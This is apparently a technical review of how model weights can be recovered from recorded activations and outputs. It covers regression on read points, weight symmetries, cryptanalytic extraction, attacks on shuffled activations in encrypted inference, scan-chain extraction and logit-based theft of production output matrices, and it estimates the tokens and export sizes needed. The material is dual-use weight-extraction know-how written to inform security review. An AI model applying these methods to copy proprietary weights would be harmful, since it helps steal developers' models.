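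Each expert is an ordinary feed-forward layer, but only the tokens that the router sends to it supply equations for its weights. If a layer sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, an expert receives one token in 16 on average. Collecting 4,096 inputs for an average expert then takes about 65,000 tokens, and a rarely used expert needs many more. The tokens that reach one expert are also likely to resemble each other, which leaves little signal in some input directions. An auditor who records only English conversation may get almost no equations for an expert that mostly handles computer code.

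The auditor also needs to know which experts processed each token. If they can read only the layer's combined output, which is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, they must solve for all the experts' W_down matrices in a single regression. The input for each token is a vector of every expert's neuron values, multiplied by the router's weight for that expert, with zeros for the experts that didn't process the token.

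### Different weights, same function

Several of these recordings reveal only a product or a combination of weights. This is often enough to run the model, because networks have symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the network computes the same.

The simplest symmetry is permutation. Swapping two rows of the expanding matrix swaps two neurons, and swapping the matching columns of W_down leaves the layer's output unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that weights recovered from scrambled activations still compute the original function, provided each layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs follow the same order. An auditor who reads neuron values in their original order recovers the weights in that order.

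Whether a neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing its output depends on the non-linear function. With ReLU, a neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes 3 × ReLU(2x), which equals 6 × ReLU(x). As *Normal Alignment* (2026) explains, the outgoing weights can absorb any positive factor from the incoming weights but not a change of sign, because flipping the sign would switch the neuron on where it should be off. GELU does not allow this rescaling, since at x = 1, 3 × GELU(2x) is 5.86 and 6 × GELU(x) is 5.05.

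*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that GELU and SiLU are each the sum of z/2 and an even function, where z is the neuron's input. Reversing the sign of the incoming weights therefore changes the neuron's output by z, and the network computes the same function only if other weights compensate. Shi and Fu (2026) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* that in a gated layer, multiplying the row u by any non-zero number and dividing the neuron's column of W_down by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged.

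Attention has a larger family of symmetries called changes of basis. Without rotation, multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by the transpose of A's inverse leaves their product M unchanged. An auditor who knows only M can factor M into any two matrices of the right size and get a head that computes the same scores. The same is true of W_V and W_O.

In Llama, a change of basis can also apply to the whole residual stream. Once the normalization gains are folded into the next matrices, applying the same rotation to every residual vector leaves each vector's root mean square unchanged, and the matrices that read from and write to the stream can absorb the rotation. If a developer exported residual vectors only after applying a secret, fixed rotation, the auditor would recover weights that differ from the developer's but still make a working model.

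All the recovered pieces must follow the same choices. If the expanding matrix uses one ordering of the neurons and W_down uses another, the copy will produce nonsense. A developer who checks a recovery against the true weights must also align the two first, or a perfect copy could look like a failure.

### Reading only the residual stream

Probes and tools that describe activations in words often need only the residual stream at one layer. In the middle of the network, reading one layer's residual stream doesn't expose both the input and the output of any weight matrix. At the start of the network, however, the residual vectors are the rows of the embedding matrix, and at the end, the last residual vectors and the logits together give the unembedding matrix, including the final gains.

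Reading before and after a block does not fix this. The difference between the two vectors is the sum of what attention and the feed-forward layer added, and the feed-forward layer's input already includes the attention output. A third read point between attention and the feed-forward layer separates their contributions. This gives the feed-forward layer's input and output, but there is still a non-linear function between its weight matrices.

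With that third read point, an auditor could use several thousand different one-token prompts to recover the sum of the products of W_V and W_O over all heads, though not the product for any single head. When a prompt contains only one token, softmax has only one score and must return 1, so attention's output is a linear function of the normalised vector. Software that adds a start marker to every prompt prevents this recovery, because each new token can then attend to the marker as well as itself.

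Li and colleagues suggest a defence that hides the opposite set of vectors. In the encrypted systems they attack, the customer computes the non-linear steps on unencrypted numbers. If the normalisation steps stay encrypted, the customer sees neuron values and attention scores but not the residual stream, and so lacks the input or the output of every matrix in a block. They say this makes weight recovery impossible, but they did not test it. Their argument rules out solving for each matrix separately, but not learning or calculating several matrices together. Sharing only residual vectors from the middle of the network also prevents solving for each matrix separately.

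### Training a substitute block

An auditor who can read the residual stream before and after a block can train a new block to turn the first set of vectors into the second. For Llama 3 8B, every recorded token supplies 4,096 target numbers, whereas the model's written output supplies one word or part of a word. The auditor can also train each block separately. Each trained block imitates the original on the recorded text, but its weights may differ from the true ones by much more than a symmetry would explain.

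In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) fitted part of a substitute this way. Their targets were small image classifiers with four transformer blocks, a residual stream of 64 entries and feed-forward layers of 128 neurons. They first estimated the direction of each row in the expanding matrix by feeding the layer specially chosen inputs. They then kept these directions fixed and fitted the remaining weights to 12,000 pairs of input and output vectors from ordinary images. Doubling the number of pairs brought little improvement.

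With the substitute in the last block, the classifier chose the same label as the original for 92.8% of test images in the GELU models and 95.0% in the SiLU models. The substitute's neurons matched the original's less well, with an average correlation of 0.71 for GELU and 0.81 for SiLU.

These results provide little evidence about imitation under read-only access to a large language model. Hasan and Vassilev replaced one feed-forward layer in a tiny network and already knew the approximate directions of its first weights. An auditor copying a language model would also have to learn those directions for dozens of blocks, and each substitute would pass its errors to the next. Training the assembled copy as a whole could correct some of these errors. Biswas and colleagues similarly combine recovery and training by protecting the directions they have already recovered while the rest of the network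 learns. They caution that exactly recovering a deep network is not an ordinary linear regression, even with numerical outputs.

### Cryptanalytic extraction

Another approach is to calculate the weights on both sides of a non-linear function from the network's responses to chosen inputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) compared this to breaking a cipher by encrypting chosen messages.

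Their attack works on ReLU networks, whose output is linear in the input except at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, and one of its neurons has incoming weights (2, −1) and an outgoing weight of 3. When this neuron switches on, the slope of the output changes by (6, −3). The other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides of the bend, so subtracting one slope from the other leaves this neuron's incoming weights multiplied by 3. The factor of 3 doesn't matter because of scaling symmetry. *Privacy*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Ozer and Yun (2026), describes finding the bends by moving along a straight line through input space, looking for intervals where the slope differs between the two ends, and repeatedly halving them. One more query per neuron determines the sign.

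Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using three million queries. The largest error in any weight was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. For deeper networks, the attacker works through the layers in order.

This proved difficult beyond the third layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) trace the failures to equations with too low a rank and to bends from later layers that the attack wrongly assigned to the layer it was working on. After fixing both problems, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, but each layer had only eight neurons. They also correct the record on a widely cited 2024 extraction of a network with 1.2 million weights, which started with the weights' absolute values and recovered only their signs.

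No efficient method can work for every deep ReLU network because, as Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out, someone could build a network whose outputs look random to anyone without the weights. Networks trained for ordinary tasks aren't designed this way, so this limit gives their developers little protection.

Carlini and colleagues considered a piecewise linear activation function, such as ReLU, to be the one assumption their attack could not do without. Later work removed it. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, extended extraction to GELU, SiLU and other functions that become nearly linear outside a narrow range, and found that some of them make neurons easier to recover than ReLU does. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*,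 covered several more functions and included cases where the attacker sees only the predicted label.

Smooth functions have no sharp bends to find, so Hasan and Vassilev use curvature instead. They estimate the curvature of a feed-forward layer's output by moving its input slightly in many directions. Each neuron adds a multiple of wwᵀ to this curvature, where w is the neuron's row in the expanding matrix. Each output's curvature is a different mixture of these terms, and an optimisation finds the set of directions that best explains all the mixtures. For an input with d entries, measuring the curvature at one point takes 2d² + 1 queries, or 8,193 for d = 64.

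The gated layers in today's language models multiply two unknown factors, so Shi and Fu add a second measurement by querying the layer at both x and −x. Because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, adding the two outputs removes the non-linear function and leaves only products of the form (g·x)(u·x), each multiplied by a column of W_down. Subtracting the outputs gives a quantity that does not depend on the sign of g. Together with the curvature, this lets them work out the direction, length and sign of each row in turn.

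| Work | Network | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons | All weights, almost exactly |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers of 8 ReLU neurons | Almost all weights; output error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space |
| Hasan and Vassilev | One feed-forward layer with 64 inputs and 128 neurons | Row directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for 87% of GELU and 91% of SiLU neurons |
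| Shi and Fu | One gated layer of Qwen3-0.6B, with 3,072 neurons and 128 of its 1,024 outputs | Median output error below 0.001% in each of six layers |
| Shi and Fu | One complete gated layer of Gemma-3-1B, with 6,912 neurons | Median output error of 0.49% |

The Qwen and Gemma results come from real language models, but Shi and Fu ran those layers in 64-bit arithmetic. The method estimates curvature by dividing a tiny difference between outputs by the square of a small step, which greatly magnifies rounding errors. When they ran part of a Qwen layer in bfloat16, the median output error was 4.6%, and only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched the stored ones exactly. The method also needs many queries, about 28 million for some Qwen layers. Regression on recorded inputs and outputs does not magnify rounding errors this way, so read points on both sides of each matrix reveal far more than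 the ability to query a whole layer.

The attacks on feed-forward layers also require the attacker to choose the exact vector that enters the layer. A read-only auditor chooses only the text, and the earlier layers determine the vector, so the auditor cannot produce a vector and its exact negative, or change a single entry by 0.003. An auditor with intervention access may be able to do both.

Even then, the place where the auditor can insert the vector matters. Hasan and Vassilev inserted theirs after the normalisation step, because normalisation adds its own curvature. Shi and Fu need inputs of very different sizes to separate the length of g from the other weights, and normalisation would make those inputs the same size. An auditor who can overwrite only the residual stream would have to adapt both methods. Someone with ordinary access to a model's final outputs faces a much harder task,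 since Shi and Fu describe working out a single layer's responses from those outputs as an unsolved problem.

### Read points and the weights they expose

The table applies when the recordings are accurate and varied enough. The residual stream just before normalisation can replace any normalised vector in the table, but the recovered matrix then includes the normalisation gains.

| Read points | Weights that the auditor can solve for | What remains unknown |
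|---|---|---|
| Starting vector for every token in the vocabulary | Embedding matrix | Nothing in Llama; a constant shift in GPT-2 |
| Normalised vector; wide vectors before the non-linear function and product | Expanding matrices | Nothing |
| Normalised vector; neuron values in an older layer | Expanding matrix, from tokens that make each neuron positive | Neurons that are rarely positive |
| Normalised vector; neuron values in a gated layer | None by regression | Both expanding matrices, unless a non-linear fit succeeds |
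| Neuron values; residual stream before and after the feed-forward layer | W_down | Nothing |
| Normalised vector; queries, keys and values | W_Q, W_K and W_V | Nothing |
| Normalised vector; attention scores or patterns | Product of W_Q and W_K for each head | How the product splits, which does not affect the function |
| Normalised vector; attention patterns; output of attention | Product of W_V and W_O for each head | How the product splits, which does not affect the function |
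| Head outputs; output of attention | W_O | Nothing |
| Normalised vector; router scores; wide vectors, neuron values and output of each expert | Router and experts | Experts that receive too few or too similar tokens |
| Final normalised vector; logits | Unembedding matrix | Nothing |
| Residual stream at one middle layer | None | All matrices |
| Residual stream before and after a block | None by regression | All matrices in the block, though a substitute may imitate them |

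## Recoveries carried out on real networks

The table above follows from algebra and assumes accurate, varied recordings. Most evidence from real networks comes from research on encryption and chip security, where people who were not supposed to learn the weights could still read activations.

### Activations in encrypted inference

Encrypted inference lets a customer use a model on a company's server without revealing their text to the server, and it is meant to keep the weights secret from the customer. Multiplying encrypted numbers by a matrix takes about two rounds of messages between the two sides, while softmax, GELU and normalisation take dozens. Li and colleagues cite estimates that these non-linear steps cause 75% to 90% of the total delay. Several designs make inference tens of times faster by leaving these steps to the customer, who receives the output of each matrix multiplication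 unencrypted, applies the public formula and returns the result encrypted.

It also gives the customer the input and output of every matrix. Li and colleagues take for granted that plain activations expose the weights, since the customer only has to solve a linear system. The first designs tried to prevent this by limiting the number of queries or using Bayesian networks, which add randomness to the weights. Work published in 2020 showed that these measures were not enough.

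In later designs, the server shuffles the entries of each vector before the customer sees them, using a new random order for each query. GELU treats every entry separately, so the customer can apply it in any order and the server can then restore the original order. A vector of 100 entries has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and the vectors in GPT-2 have 768 or more entries, so the customer can't feasibly guess the right one. The customer also can't build a design matrix, because the fifth entry of one recorded vector and the fifth entry of the next belong to different neurons.

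### Why shuffling fails

Shuffling changes the order of the numbers but not their values. Suppose a layer produces (0.31, −1.20, 0.85) and the customer receives (0.85, 0.31, −1.20). A second, almost identical run arrives in another order as (−1.2001, 0.8502, 0.3101). The customer can pair each number with the nearest one in the first vector and reorder the second vector to match. After many such runs, all the vectors follow one order. The customer never learns whether it is the original order, but doesn't need to, because reordering hidden units doesn't change the model's function.

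The runs must be close enough to match but not identical, since identical runs add no new equations. Changing a word in the prompt would change the activations too much, so Li and colleagues used the repeated prompt described earlier. The encryption software keeps 18 binary places by default and rounds the last one partly at random, so the errors that separate the runs start at about 0.000004.

The matching was tested on GPT-2 and on Pythia-70m, a small open model. In Pythia's vectors of 2,048 neuron values, it put at least 2,046 entries in the right place on average with 18 binary places of precision, and at least 1,996 with 14. The remaining mistakes did little harm, because two entries are easily confused only when their values are almost equal.

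Li and colleagues assumed that the customer chooses the prompts but cannot alter the activations. An auditor with read-only access is in the same position, but may also see the entries in their true order.

### How good the recovered weights were

Li and colleagues used 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m, 16 times the model's largest dimension. The paper gives 49,512 for GPT-2, which is probably a typo for 49,152 (16 × 3,072). They estimate that either attack would cost less than a dollar at OpenAI's prices for unencrypted queries, but a company offering encrypted inference would probably charge more.

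In most cases the recovered weights differed from the true ones by between 0.0001 and 0.01, apparently averaged over all the entries of a matrix. The differences were smallest for Pythia's W_O matrices, at 0.001 or less, and largest for GPT-2's W_down matrices, reaching 0.077 in the last block. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are only about 0.00012 apart, so none of these matrices came close to an exact copy.

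Li and colleagues tested whether the copies worked by measuring their perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about each next token. A score of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Version | Perplexity of Pythia-70m | Perplexity of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
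| Recovered copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Before fine-tuning, the copy of GPT-2 typically gave the correct next token about 44% of the probability that the original gave it. For Pythia the figure was 72%. The copies were clearly damaged but still worked as language models. Fine-tuning, or further training, took at most six minutes and removed nearly all of the difference.

Li and colleagues call this near-lossless recovery, but their comparison can't support so strong a claim. They fine-tuned the copies but not the originals, and they do not name the text they used. If it resembled the test text, fine-tuning would probably have improved the originals too, and GPT-2's remaining gap would be larger than 0.04. Still, nobody could train GPT-2 from random weights in six minutes, so the copy must have got most of its ability from its starting weights.

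Some of those starting weights may not have come from the attack. The reported errors cover only the matrices inside the blocks, which hold about 85 million of GPT-2's 124 million weights and about 19 million of Pythia's 70 million. Almost all the others are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Repeating a single prompt reveals embedding rows only for the tokens in that prompt, and the paper does not explain where the rest came from in the tested copies. If the original embeddings were kept, the perplexity scores are for a model that was only partly recovered.

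An auditor with unshuffled activations can use varied prompts, which make the regression much better conditioned, and should recover more accurate weights from the same number of tokens. In one Pythia layer, the error ranged only from 0.0153 to 0.0183 across the condition-number limits mentioned earlier, so the choice of limit explains little of it. The most likely cause is that the repeated prompt barely covered some input directions. Li and colleagues did not run the regression on varied text for either model.

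They also warn that recovery becomes less accurate as models grow. Their evidence is that GPT-2 had larger errors than Pythia, and that W_down usually had larger errors than the expanding matrix, which has a quarter as many inputs. Recovering a wider layer requires inputs that vary in more directions, and the tiny rounding differences between repeated runs provide little of that variation. Accuracy may decline much less for an auditor who can use any text, although larger models will still need more data.

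### A second attack on shuffled activations

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, broke a different encrypted system, SAFHIRE, without matching similar runs. SAFHIRE lets the customer send any vector into any layer. If the customer sends a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the layer returns the weights that multiply that input, plus the bias, in shuffled order. The encryption adds noise, but rounding removes it completely, because the noise must stay below half the gap between permitted values for the system to decrypt correctly. The customer then sorts the numbers, so a column of weights (2, −1, 3) always becomes (−1, 2, 3), however the server shuffled it.

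Kim and Lee used 5,712 queries to recover, without error, the sorted values of every column in all 21 layers of ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. Reshuffling for every query made no difference. They got the same result in a simulation of ViT-B/16, a transformer image model with 86 million weights.

The attacker learns which values a column contains but not which output each value belongs to, so they still can't run the model. But the sorted values are enough to identify it. Kim and Lee used them to tell apart 20 ResNet-20 models trained from different random initial weights, and to match 15 fine-tuned models to the models they came from. This could expose a developer who secretly built a product on someone else's model. An auditor with read-only access could not use this method, because it requires choosing the exact input to a layer.

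SEEK, an older attack on encrypted inference that Kim and Lee summarise, also depends on altering activations. It recovered the weights of an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters to within about 0.03%, but took about 500 million queries. Regression needs far fewer queries because each one gives an equation for every output of every layer.

The two groups disagree about which published systems are at risk. Li and colleagues list STIP, Centaur and PermLLM among the designs that show customers shuffled activations. Kim and Lee say that STIP and Centaur keep the intermediate activations hidden and reveal only the final output, while PermLLM shuffles the order of the tokens instead of the entries in each vector. If Kim and Lee are right, the attack on GPT-2 defeats a general design but applies to fewer existing systems than Li and colleagues suggest.

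### Test circuits on chips

The clearest demonstration of regression on unshuffled activations comes from hardware. Manufacturers build circuits called scan chains into chips, connecting the internal registers so that a tester can read their contents and look for faults. If the chip runs a neural network, the registers can contain the network's layer outputs, while the weights may be in protected storage that the tester cannot reach.

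*Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* (Potluri and Aysu, 2021) showed how a testing company could use a chip's scan chain to copy the network. The attacker finds an input that switches on a chosen ReLU neuron, then slightly changes one entry of that input. If raising the entry by 1 raises the neuron's output by 0.2, the weight connecting them is 0.2. To recover a weight in a deeper layer, the attacker looks for an input that switches on just one neuron in the layer before it.

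On a simulated chip, the attack recovered a network with 128 hidden neurons and 100,480 parameters using about 43,000 queries, with a largest error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The cryptanalytic attack of 2020 described earlier, which used only the network's final output, needed about 70 times as many queries for a network of the same shape, and its errors were almost a million times larger.

Measuring one weight at a time leaves most of each recording unused. In *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Jiang, Potluri and Ho fed random inputs to the network, recorded every layer's output and solved for each layer's weights by least squares. Their networks used the sigmoid, a non-linear function that gives a different output for every input, so the attacker could calculate the function's inputs from its recorded outputs.

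This method was tested on 14 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The largest had 784 inputs, 2,048 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, with about 1.6 million weights in all. Copying it took 2,049 queries, one for each of the 2,048 inputs to the output layer plus one for the bias, which is the minimum the algebra allows. The one-weight-at-a-time attack needed about 3.3 million queries. Both copies matched the original's accuracy of 97.9%.

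Deeper networks had poorly covered directions because many neurons in their later layers produced values very close to 0 or 1 whatever the input. In one network, the inputs to the third layer had rank 46, but solving for that layer required rank 65. Many sets of weights therefore fit the layer, and Jiang and colleagues chose the smallest. The copy still classified 97.21% of test images correctly, the same as the original. Across all 14 networks, each copy's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. The earlier attack failed on five of the deeper networks, producing copies that did little better than guessing.

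This experiment closely matches the situation of an auditor who can read every layer, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Jiang and colleagues simulated the networks in 64-bit arithmetic, so the recordings had almost no rounding error. They also fed random numbers directly into the first layer, while an auditor of a language model has to find text that produces varied inputs.

### Output matrices of commercial models

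All the attacks described so far need activations from inside the network. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of several commercial models from output scores alone. They targeted the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into logits.

The attack works because the vocabulary is much larger than the final vector. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a final vector with two entries. Its three logits are weighted sums of the same two numbers, so the logit vectors all lie on one plane, however many prompts the attacker tries. In a real model, the attacker collects more logit vectors than the final vector has entries and calculates their singular values. The number of large singular values equals the length of the final vector. From the corresponding directions, the attacker recovers the matrix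 that maps the final vector to logits, multiplied by an unknown square matrix.

Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's interface gave log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues worked out the remaining logits by raising the scores of a few tokens at a time and comparing each token with a fixed reference token.

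"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering the full output matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with the company's permission, for an estimated $4 and $12. OpenAI confirmed that the models' final activation vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 entries. The matrices were recovered up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix, and after allowing for this, the typical error in a weight was 0.0007 or less. The paper also reports finding the vector length for GPT-3.5 Turbo but withholds the figure at OpenAI's request. It estimates that recovering that model's matrix would cost several thousand dollars at most, though the researchers did not attempt it.

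In a test on the open model LLaMA 65B with all the logits available, Carlini and colleagues recovered a 32,000 by 8,192 matrix, or about 262 million weights, up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. That square matrix has about 67 million entries, so a large part of the information was still missing. An auditor who could also read the final normalised vector could recover the weights without this ambiguity.

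On GPT-2, the attack counted 757 dimensions instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model, whose final vectors effectively use only 757 directions. A regression on those vectors would have trouble with the other 11 directions.

After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues do not describe the exact changes. They suggested, among other defenses, replacing score adjustments with a list of banned tokens and refusing any request that combines score adjustments with log probabilities. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last matrix, because the earlier steps of the model are non-linear. An auditor with read points inside the model avoids that obstacle by recording the values on either side of each non-linear step.

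### The largest recoveries

A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no recovery of a complete language model with a billion or more parameters from its activations. Shi and Fu's attack on Gemma-3-1B, described earlier, targeted a model of that size, but they recovered only one feed-forward layer and chose that layer's inputs.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes another attack on a large model, which relies on a different kind of leak. It targets systems that let customers run a company's model on their own computers. The customer's graphics processor holds the real weights in a scrambled order, and a secure area of the main processor keeps the order secret. The secure area adds noise to disguise the numbers it sends out. To save time, it makes all its noise from a small set of stored vectors, ten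 in the main experiments.

An attacker who sends in only zeros gets back only noise, and a few more than ten samples are enough to work out every direction the noise can take. The attacker can then filter out the noise and follow each entry to its scrambled position. In a simulation, Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secret order in about six minutes for Llama 3 8B and about 100 minutes for a model with 405 billion parameters. The rebuilt Llama scored 82.34% on a set of mathematics problems, the same as the original. But the attacker already had the values of the weights and only needed to put them in order, so the simulation did not test how well regression works at that scale.

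| Work | Largest network | What the attacker had | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potluri and Aysu | Digit classifier, 100,480 parameters | Chosen inputs; outputs of every layer | All weights, almost exactly |
| Jiang and colleagues | Digit classifier, 1.6 million weights | Random inputs; outputs of every layer | A copy with the same accuracy |
| Kim and Lee | ViT-B/16, 86 million weights | Chosen inputs to each layer; shuffled outputs | Exact values in each column, but not their order |
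| Li and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Chosen prompts; shuffled activations | Approximate matrices in every block, about 85 million weights |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA 65B | Chosen prompts; all logits | One matrix of 262 million weights, up to an unknown transformation |
| Saini and colleagues | One layer of Llama 3.1 405B | Scrambled weights; access to the secure area | The order of that layer's weights |

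GPT-2 is the largest model in the table whose weights were recovered by regression on internal activations. Llama 3 8B has about 65 times as many weights, but it would be less than 65 times as hard to recover. Regression handles each matrix separately, so the difficulty of any one calculation depends on the number of inputs to that matrix. A matrix has at most 3,072 inputs in GPT-2 and 14,336 in Llama 3 8B, less than five times as many. Most of the other extra weights come from additional outputs and blocks, whose weights the auditor can solve for using the same recorded tokens.

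The small experiments don't show how well ordinary text covers the input directions of a large model, or how much the errors in dozens of recovered blocks accumulate when the copy runs. Anyone with enough computing power could measure both on Llama 3 8B, because its true weights are public.

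## Estimating how many tokens and how much exported data recovery needs

A reviewer who knows a model's dimensions can estimate how much recording would expose its weights, although nobody can simply scale up the results from small networks. The estimate covers both the number of tokens the auditor may record and the amount of data that may leave the developer's servers.

### Counting tokens

A model computes a vector at every read point in every block for each token it processes, so each token adds one row to every layer's design matrix. Li and colleagues point out that the number of queries therefore grows with the model's largest dimension, regardless of how many weights it has. An auditor who has recorded enough tokens to recover the matrix with the most inputs, usually W_down, has enough to recover all the others.

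*Apertus* (2025) describes two open models that show the effect. The larger has 70 billion weights and 43,008 inputs to W_down, while the smaller has 8 billion weights and 21,504 inputs. The larger model therefore needs only twice as many tokens. Its minimum of 43,008 tokens is about 32,000 words.

The minimum number of tokens is of little use in practice, because it leaves no room for rounding errors. If a layer has d perfectly random inputs and the auditor records n tokens, the singular values of the design matrix lie roughly between √n − √d and √n + √d. At the minimum, where n equals d, the lower end is close to zero, and for 32,768 inputs the condition number is typically around 100,000. It falls to about 6 with twice the minimum and to 1.7 with 16 times the minimum. Real text covers the input directions much less evenly, so it needs a larger margin. The 16-fold margin from the GPT-2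 attack is a reasonable planning figure, though that attack repeated a single prompt, and nobody seems to have measured the margin for a large model with varied text. A reviewer worried about leaks should assume that recovery could become practical at about twice the minimum.

In a mixture of experts, each expert sees only some of the tokens. If a matrix has d inputs and a share p of all tokens reaches it, the auditor needs about

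k × d / p

tokens, where k is the safety margin. For an ordinary layer p is 1. The matrix with the largest d/p sets the total for the model.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the dimensions of V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights. Each of its 61 layers has 384 routed experts, six of which process each token, so p averages 1/64. An expert has 7,168 inputs, which makes the minimum 458,752 tokens. DeepSeek trained the model to spread tokens fairly evenly over the experts, but an auditor's text may be much narrower than the training data. If an expert gets a tenth of the average share, its minimum rises to 4.6 million tokens. In the first three layers, a fixed rule assigns each token to experts based on the token's identity, so the auditor can reach an expert that receives few tokens by choosing the right words.

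These figures assume the auditor can read each expert's output separately. If the interface shows only the combined output, all 384 W_down matrices share a single regression, and the minimum is about 1.18 million tokens.

A larger model can need fewer tokens. *Kimi K3* describes an open model with 2.8 trillion weights and 896 experts per layer, 16 of which process each token. The model shortens each vector to 3,584 entries before the experts receive it. Each expert has half as many inputs as in V4-Pro and processes a slightly larger share of tokens, so the minimum is 200,704 tokens, less than half of V4-Pro's.

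### The data for one feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer of the older design has one expanding matrix and one contracting matrix. With a width of 8,192 and a hidden width of 32,768, the two matrices hold 2 × 8,192 × 32,768 weights, or about 537 million, which take up 1.07 GB at two bytes each.

Suppose the auditor exports the input, the hidden vector before the non-linear function, and the output. Each token then takes 49,152 numbers, or about 98 kilobytes. W_down has 32,768 inputs, so the auditor needs at least that many tokens, for an export of 3.2 GB, three times the size of the weights. Collecting 16 times the minimum number of tokens, as a margin, raises the export to 52 GB.

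Much of this data is redundant. The expanding matrix has only 8,192 inputs, so 8,192 tokens are enough to solve for it. The auditor can then calculate the hidden vectors from the inputs, and needs to export only inputs and outputs for the remaining 24,576 tokens. This reduces the total to 1.6 GB.

If the auditor has already recovered all the earlier layers, they don't need to export the inputs either, because they chose the text and can compute the inputs by running it through those layers. That leaves the hidden vectors for 8,192 tokens and the outputs for 32,768 tokens. Together these come to 1.07 GB, exactly the size of the weights, because recovering a matrix with d inputs and m outputs takes d tokens with m numbers each, and the matrix has d × m weights.

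Working this close to the limit is risky for the auditor because errors in the calculated inputs build up from block to block. Exporting the true residual stream every few blocks would stop the build-up and add little exported data.

An auditor who can run calculations on the developer's side can also use many more tokens than the minimum without a large export. The sums XᵀX and XᵀY for both matrices contain about 1.1 billion distinct numbers, or 8.9 GB at eight bytes each, whether they cover a hundred thousand tokens or a hundred million. If the auditor may also solve the regression there, only the estimated weights need to be exported.

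### The information floor

A counting argument sets a minimum on the data that any method needs. If an auditor receives B bits in total, those bits can take at most 2^B different values, and each value leads to one guess at the weights. If the true weights are equally likely to be any of 2^H sets, guaranteed recovery therefore requires B to be at least H. An auditor who falls k bits short succeeds with probability at most 2^(−k).

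Carlini and colleagues used the same reasoning to check how efficient their attack on commercial models was. Some interfaces return only the most likely token, which limits the information in each answer. Dividing the information in a logit by the information in an answer gives a minimum of 1.5 to 3.6 queries per logit for any attacker, depending on the precision wanted. Their best attack used only about one more query per logit than this minimum.

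A 16-bit weight contains fewer than 16 bits of information, because some values are much more common than others. *ZipServ* (2026) measured this in several open models, including Llama 3 8B. The sign and seven fraction bits of a bfloat16 weight are close to random, but the eight-bit exponent, which sets the weight's rough size, carries only about 2.6 to 2.7 bits of information. Each weight therefore carries about 10.6 bits in total, so software can compress the weights by about a third without loss. For the example layer, that lowers the floor from 1.07 GB to about 0.71 GB.

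*LCT* (2026), which covers compression during training, calculates that random numbers from a bell curve would contain almost the same amount of information, 10.46 bits, so the figure for the weights is not a sign of hidden structure. It also finds that the exponents in activations are predictable, so compression shrinks the auditor's export too. A reviewer who sets a limit in gigabytes should say whether it applies before or after compression.

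An auditor who wants only a functionally equivalent copy can leave out the order of the 32,768 neurons, but this saves only log₂(32,768!) bits, or about 56 kilobytes.

The floor applies to exact recovery of all the weights, and most thieves need less than that. Half the data can still be enough to recover half the matrices exactly. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a small language model still worked well at 1.15 bits per weight, after some retraining. They compressed the weights directly, and recorded activations are less compact, but an export limit just below the size of the weight file still leaves no safety margin.

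### When the auditor already knows most of the weights

The argument also assumes that the auditor starts with no knowledge of the weights. Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model that anyone can download. They often use low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts the change to each matrix to a small number r of independent directions. Such a change can be described with only r × (d + m) numbers. With r = 16, the changes to both matrices in the example layer come to 1.3 million numbers, or 2.6 MB, about 400 times less than the layer's weights.

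A rank-one change shows how the auditor could exploit this. Suppose fine-tuning adds (a·x)b to the output for input x, where a and b are fixed vectors the auditor doesn't know. For the input (1, 1), the auditor subtracts the open model's output and finds a difference of (2, 4). This difference lies along b, so the auditor can set b = (1, 2), which makes a·x = 2. For the next input, (1, 2), the auditor needs only the first entry of the difference, which is 1. The two equations a₁ + a₂ = 2 and a₁ + 2a₂ = 1 then give a = (3, −1).

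After the first token, the auditor needs only one number from each further token instead of a whole vector. The auditor still needs one token for every entry of a, so recovering a change to W_down in the example layer takes 32,768 tokens whatever the change's rank. It may take many more in practice, because the change in the output is small and the rounding errors are as large as before.
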